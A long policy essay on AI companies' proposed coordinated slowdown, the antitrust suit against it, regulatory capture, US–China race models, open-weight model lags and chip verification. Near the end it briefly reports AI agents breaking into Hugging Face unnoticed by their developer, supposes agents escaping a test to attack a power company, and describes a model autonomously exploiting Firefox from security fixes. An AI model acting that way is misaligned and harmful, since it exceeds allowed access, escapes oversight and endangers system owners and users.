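On September 18, 2026, six days after the leaders of the biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. Their central claim is that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

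The plaintiffs object to companies deciding together in private to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the case as a defence of safety and says AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies control the precautions through self-serving agreements.

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It cites Amodei's September essay and the same-day responses from Altman, Musk and Hassabis. It also cites the July letter in which AI company employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That phrase supports the argument that the companies had a motive to act together, but the employees asked for government help and did not promise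 a delay.

A court must first decide whether the statements plausibly describe an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by customers against telephone companies because the complaint showed only that the companies had behaved alike. The AI leaders went further by publicly endorsing one proposal within hours. But people can endorse a policy without promising one another to follow it, and the proposal said that some of the coordination would need government support.

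The subscribers must also show that they lost something. Four days after the endorsements, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody had named a model that would arrive later as a result. The lack of a named delay gives critics reason to doubt the companies' sincerity, but it also helps the companies in court. Anthropic has since delayed some of its work, but it can argue that it did so alone.

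The companies had not commented when Huamani reported on the case the day after the subscribers filed it. Cases like this usually take months to reach a first ruling on whether they can continue, so a decision by early December would have been unusually quick.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work on safety. They were partly discussing different things. Companies can usually compare safety tests without a waiver, but Amodei also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress.

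The companies may have asked for more than he described. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Regulators could not grant complete protection. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but only Congress can take away the right of subscribers and states to sue.

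The official response was mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", a business term for keeping competitors out. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, but other senators had sought to add one to a defence bill (Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

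When the White House announced its accord with six companies at the end of September, Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That makes a joint slowdown unlikely, because the administration does not want to order one and is suspicious of companies that want permission to arrange their own.

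For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. One answer it offered was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can recognise genuine and narrowly tailored safety cooperation. Felstead, who is less confident about existing law, opposes a general exemption but wants the agencies to explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. Such guidance would reassure companies about joint testing, but judges would still decide whether an agreement to slow down was illegal per se.

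### Who would profit from a limit?

Regulatory capture happens when regulation serves the regulated companies at the public's expense. David Sacks has repeatedly accused Amodei of pursuing it. In August, he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the slow government offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks later called Amodei's November outline for a law "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

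Karpf wants stronger government control, and his *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes the charge in more detail. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and that a commercial race is dangerous, but argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic. For example, if a law required every developer to run the tests Anthropic already runs, Anthropic would pay little extra and its rivals might pay a great deal.

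Karpf also expects evaluators who work inside AI companies to lose their independence. He writes that Anthropic advertises junior jobs paying around $400,000 a year, and that an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for one. He compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts. So far the evidence is mixed. METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk report, but Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

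Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The critics therefore agree about the companies' motives but not about the remedy. Sacks fears excessive regulation, while Karpf fears that companies will regulate themselves.

Leading companies could profit from a slowdown. In the simple model of creative destruction, an innovation that earns $100 million a year is worth $400 million if a rival overtakes it after five years on average. If a slowdown stretched that time to ten years, it would be worth about $667 million. A limit on training would also let every company spend less on computing power without falling behind its rivals.

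How much a limit protects the leaders depends on its design:

| Rule | Burden on newcomers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for only a few developers | Very heavy | Everyone else has to stay out |
| The same safety review for every model | Heavy | Much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one |
| Money put up in advance to pay for accidents | Heavy | Established companies can raise it more easily |
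| Ban on open-weight frontier models | Heavy for some | Companies such as Moonshot use them to win customers |
| Cap on improvement over a developer's own last model | Heavy | It fixes the ranking |
| One ceiling on capability for all developers | Light at first | The leaders reach it first |
| Duties only for the largest training runs | Light at first | Most newcomers are exempt |

The two kinds of limit on capability affect rivals differently. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some test and a rival's scores 80. If no developer may improve on its own last model by more than 20%, their next models can score at most 120 and 96, and the rival can't catch up while the leader keeps improving at the maximum rate. Under a common ceiling of 120, the rival could match the leader.

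Who would gain from Amodei's waiting period would depend on how regulators measured progress. If they compared each new model with the developer's own previous one, a company might have to wait even when it was only catching up with its rivals. If they compared it with the best model in the industry, only a company that surpassed that model would have to wait.

### Evidence of sincerity

Whether a company sincerely fears a catastrophe or is acting selfishly, the rule it proposes can be useful, and it can also protect the company's profits. Governments should therefore judge the rule mainly by its effects. Sincerity matters more when a government has to rely on a company's promises or on information that only the company has.

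Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a company can ask for both regulation and an exemption without contradicting itself. It might prefer a law and want permission to coordinate in case Congress does not pass one. Trump has said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right, they are unlikely to be asking for it to increase their profits.

A sacrifice that a company could not easily fake would be better evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Figures for each decision would let outsiders check how much it gave up. Outsiders can more easily observe that Anthropic has postponed its next training run until January and that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions partly answer TechRadar's complaint, although neither company has accepted a long delay.

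Private lobbying is another test. The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker than the law Amodei outlined in public six weeks later. He may have changed his mind, or the company may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. If Anthropic now lobbies for the stricter version, including the parts that would restrict Anthropic most, the critics' case will be weaker.

Karpf's own test is whether Amodei is worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and he says Amodei is not. The listing matters because shareholders may demand faster growth. But going ahead with it does not show that Amodei's warnings are insincere, since a company could want both the money and a rule that slowed everyone down.

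A government could also tax away the extra profit that a slowdown brought to the leaders. In the example of the $100 million innovation, the tax would take the $267 million that the slowdown added to its value. A company that feared a catastrophe would still support the slowdown, but one that wanted only the money would no longer have a reason to.

### Wanting a rule for everyone

Companies can also want a common rule without seeking an advantage over anyone. In 1973, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of ice hockey players. Many played without helmets, partly because a helmet might make them slightly less effective, but some said they would vote for a rule that made everyone wear one. Under such a rule, each player would give up a small advantage for a safer game, and none would gain an edge over the others.

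AI developers in a prisoner's dilemma would be in the same position, as would the companies in Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' crowded race. They would gain from a common rule because it would lower the risk of catastrophe, and that would also benefit customers, newcomers and everyone else. Members of an ordinary cartel, by contrast, profit because their customers pay more.

The hockey example leaves out newcomers and customers. A league can make every player wear a helmet, but an AI rule might also keep new competitors out, and customers would have to wait for better models. Even so, covering newcomers does not prove regulatory capture. If new companies were exempt and could race ahead, the others would soon want to race too. The rule would need to cover any company that approached the frontier, but need not burden a small company building customer service chatbots.

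This reply justifies a common limit, but not letting the companies choose it. They know their own models best, but they also stand to gain the most from a limit that suits them. Outside evaluators can check whether a company complies, but nobody has elected them to decide how much risk the public should accept. A government agency could also come to serve the companies it regulates, though courts can review its decisions and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. Amodei's November outline gives the final decision to the government, which answers part of Karpf's objection to Amodei's earlier plan.

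The Supreme Court also left this choice to Congress when it ruled that judges could not decide whether competition was too dangerous for the engineering profession. Until Congress or an agency acts, a developer that wants to slow down faces the least antitrust risk in the United States if it makes that decision alone.

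## Can one company or country slow down if its rivals do not?

A developer that slows down alone avoids antitrust trouble, but its rivals may not slow down. If they are less careful, or answer to an authoritarian government, its restraint could leave everyone in more danger. Some people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously oppose limits for this reason. Whether they are right depends partly on how far ahead the careful developer is, and partly on whether its rivals would also stop if each side could verify that the other had stopped.

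### The argument from less careful rivals

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can reduce the risk by slowing down, but only until they catch up. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless one, and only the first system to launch matters. The careful developer's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it launched today, and every three months of safety work would lower that by five percentage points. The rival's system would have a 35% chance. If the careful developer waits three months, it cuts the risk to 15%. If it waits six, the rival launches first and the risk is 35%.

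When countries compete, people also fear what the winner would do with a system that worked perfectly. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known version of this argument. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He thought China could catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing American methods. But he also wanted democracies to have a large enough lead that they could use some of it to make AI safe.

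The version now common in Washington largely drops that last part. The law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which never became law. The ban's supporters said that America would lose to China without it.

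President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). He also dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero has no reason to give up any of a lead for safety.

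The argument also assumes that the rivals are less careful, and the evidence for this is mixed. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks, and that the model refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. But Moonshot, another Chinese company, deliberately gave up some of its Kimi model's hacking ability, and an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

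### How large is the lead?

Most estimates of the lead compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first scored as high on a general index. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days.

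Other comparisons of open and closed models have used different tests. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, by Barry for Epoch AI, used cybersecurity tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tasks and found that the gap, which was between six and ten months for earlier models, had narrowed. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 tests, eight of which used private questions.

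| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
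| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. A model can be nearly level with the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, for example. But the choice of skill can't explain all of the disagreement, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity.

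The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. By Raschka's method, Kimi was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on November 4, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. It will shrink suddenly when somebody releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity estimate in October, before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The difference between public and private tests is a more serious problem for the low estimates. Developers can train their models on questions like those in a public test, or on the questions themselves, so a high score may overstate what a model can do. If the private tests are the better guide, open-weight models are months further behind than the popular rankings suggest.

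All these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. Suppose an American company used its model internally for three months before launching it, while Moonshot launched Kimi after two weeks of internal use. A public gap of 93 days would then mean a real gap of about 170 days. The estimates also cover only open-weight models, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, are available only through the developer's own service. The best Chinese model could therefore be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model.

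### Fewer chips, similar models

The United States has a much bigger lead in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If both countries' purchases grew at that rate, China would be adding about as much each quarter as the United States did just over two years earlier. So far, China has not outbuilt the United States, which Aschenbrenner feared it might do.

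The shortage affects Chinese companies' business. In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the model's parameters let other companies run it on their own chips.

A country can be two years behind in chips but only a few months behind in models if following is easier than leading. A follower already knows which methods worked, and it can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. But the chip shortage could matter more if AI systems take over AI research, because a country with seven times as many chips could run seven times as many automated researchers.

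### How much delay a lead allows

Suppose the United States leads China by three months of progress at full American speed. If China moves equally fast, the United States would lose its lead after halting for three months or working at half speed for six. If a chip shortage holds China to half of America's full speed, the United States could halt for six months before losing its lead, or work at half speed indefinitely and keep it.

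If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the American lead would last longer. Raschka's figures fit this explanation, since for more than two years major open-weight models have mostly arrived two to six months behind the leaders, despite huge changes in how much computing power the leaders use. But other explanations also fit, and nobody has tested what a follower does when the leader stops.

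A three-month lead would cover the delay of about two months that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period. The extra year or two that Amodei would like for safety research would exceed that lead, unless China was much slower or slowed down too. Using up the whole lead would also be risky because it would leave the two sides level, and in Armstrong and his colleagues' model, that is when each has the most reason to neglect safety.

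An American company has less room to slow down alone than the United States does, because its closest rivals are also American. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability from a model that OpenAI had released in September. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI would probably pass it long before China's Moonshot did. A law that slowed every American developer would leave only foreign rivals free to catch up. Competition from China is therefore a weaker argument against a short national limit than it first appears.

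The gap also determines how long everyone else has to prepare. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the weakness. In an offline test, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model broke into six recent versions without human help by building web pages that could read a visitor's files, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

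American restraint would not have stopped this, because the model was Chinese and anyone could download it. But closed models had reached about the same level of hacking skill six or seven months earlier, and their developers could have used that time to help others fix their software. A leading developer can do this without slowing down.

### Is winning worth the risk?

Abiri accepts that AI raises real questions of national security but thinks deregulation makes a country less safe. He first objects that speed gives only a temporary advantage, because AI spreads so fast. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A percentage can mislead, since the last few points on a test may take longest to gain. Raschka's figures, which give the gap in days, show a lead that has been short but has not disappeared. The gap was 71 days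 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

A short lead can be used to argue for or against slowing down. Abiri concludes that it is foolish to give up safety rules for an advantage that lasts months. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement could reply that a few months might be enough to make the advantage permanent, and that a country with such a small lead should not waste any of it.

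He also argues that good rules can speed up innovation, because companies know what they have to do and investors face less uncertainty. He acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. Rules on exhaust fumes, for example, may have encouraged better cars. His argument works better for safety tests and clear liability than for a pause, because a rule meant to delay AI training can hardly speed it up.

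In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether even a powerful country acting selfishly should race. They think supporters of racing make three mistakes.

The first is to underestimate the danger. Racing leaves less time for safety research, and it can make nuclear war more likely. Even if the AI itself would have been safe, a government that believed its rival was months from an unbeatable military advantage might attack while it still could.

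The second is to overestimate the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines might still be able to retaliate against a much more advanced enemy, and it could keep working on its own AI or steal the winner's. If losing the race means being poorer and less powerful for some years, rather than permanent subjection, a country should accept far less risk to win it. But nobody knows what a superintelligence could do to an enemy's weapons, so the worst case is hard to rule out.

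Their third criticism is that supporters of racing ignore the alternatives. Countries could negotiate, offer each other incentives to cooperate and perhaps use carefully designed threats, such as threatening to sabotage a project that tried to pull far ahead. Threats could go wrong, since a country might mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one. The main problem is that these alternatives depend on the rival responding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a good case against speeding up, but a weaker one for stopping while the rival refuses to talk.

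### The probabilities that change the game

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this refusal is less likely than many people think. It compares the value of winning, W, with the loss from a catastrophe, D, when the probability of catastrophe is p. Losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and nothing changes if neither side builds the AI. The average results for one side are

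races alone = (1 − p)W − pD

both race = −pD

waits while its rival races = −(1 − p)W − pD

The middle line has no W in it because each side is equally likely to win or lose. Racing alone is worse than both waiting, which gives 0, when

p > W / (W + D)

Above a certain risk of catastrophe, the race is an assurance game, meaning that neither side gains by racing if the other holds back. Suppose winning is worth 100 and a catastrophe costs 900. The threshold is then 10%, where the expected value of racing alone is zero. At a risk of 5%, racing alone is worth 50 on average, so each side is tempted to break an agreement to slow down. At 20%, it loses 100 on average, so neither side is tempted.

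With the same payoffs, slowing down is worthwhile for each side only if it thinks the probability that the other will also slow down is above (1 − p)W / pD. The table applies this formula to the two risk estimates given earlier, a median of 5% among AI researchers and about 20% from Amodei and Musk.

| Loss from a catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | Threshold risk | Confidence needed at a 5% risk | Confidence needed at a 20% risk |
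|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | None is enough | None is enough |
| 9 times as large | 10% | None is enough | 44% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 19% | 4% |

In the middle row, the essay's conclusion holds for Amodei and Musk but not for the typical researcher. The essay describes nine as a cautious figure, because a catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably human extinction. But some leaders may value winning very highly. Someone who hoped advanced AI would save him from dying of old age might think winning was almost as good as a catastrophe was bad, which would put the threshold close to 50%.

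If losing the race is not so bad, a very low risk of catastrophe makes agreement even harder. Suppose losing is half as bad as winning is good, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the risk is below about 2.7%, each side would prefer that both race rather than both wait.

The essay relies mostly on estimates from the heads of AI companies, but governments would have to sign a treaty. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping says it must develop under human control. If Trump puts the risk to humanity near zero, the calculation places him in a prisoner's dilemma or worse, regardless of Amodei's estimate.

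Where the essay's conclusion holds, it supports only a joint halt, provided that each side can tell whether the other has stopped. If its rival races, a country does worse by stopping than by racing too. With a 20% risk and the middle row's values, it loses 260 on average if only its rival races and 180 if both do.

### What inspectors could check

Because so few companies make advanced chips, governments could register each chip when it is sold and later check roughly where it is by timing its reply to a signal. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender, since nothing travels faster than light. That is precise enough to show that a chip sold to a buyer in Texas is not in Shanghai.

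Inspectors could also compare a data centre's electricity supply with the number of chips its owner has declared. Each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, so 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 125,000 American homes.

Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. They could check a random sample of the chips. If 5% of the chips at a site had taken part in a secret run, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time.

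Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know exist. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, as many as xAI's first large data centre had when it opened in 2024.

Other activities leave even less to inspect. A researcher can think of a better training method without using a chip, and can test it in a small experiment. When a company uses its existing model to do AI research, the work looks much like answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning also looks like this, because the model spends much of its training producing answers for a program to score. An agreement that limited large training runs might therefore miss the process that could turn a small lead into a large one.

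Inspectors would also have to detect cheating quickly. If one side could win the race within three months of starting to cheat, a yearly inspection could come too late.

### Export controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls protect America's lead without requiring China's consent, so they appeal to people who want to slow down but distrust China. They probably explain part of the difference between 72% and 10%, though American companies would have bought many chips anyway.

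But the controls also make it harder to agree on a joint slowdown. If Americans ask for restraint while withholding chips, Chinese leaders may conclude that the Americans only want to stay ahead. Amodei is open to that suspicion because he wants both to cooperate with China and to prevent it from becoming the dominant AI power. Chinese state media called his warnings "fearmongering" intended to give America an advantage, while Trump thought such warnings helped China.

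The controls also complicate inspections, because they give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which an American register would not cover. If the United States instead sold China chips that could confirm their location, it would know more about what China had but would lose some of its lead. It could offer to sell those chips in return for inspections. For now the two governments have kept chip controls separate from safety. The controls were not part of the discussion when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials on September 20, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

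### The September agreement

Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They would also hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

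The announcement left most of the details open. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also use different names for the subject. The White House wrote that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's version uses "AI" throughout, as does *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

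Neither version limits what anyone may build, and the American government has ruled out going much further. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

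China's public position is more open to cooperation. Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". That wording covers criminals and terrorists more clearly than the race between the two governments, and Xi did not offer to slow down Chinese developers. He also said that AI must stay under human control, which suggests some shared fear of an accident, but a government can say this without committing to anything.

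The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could persuade them otherwise. But the caller would need to know the facts, and in July OpenAI did not realise at first that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.
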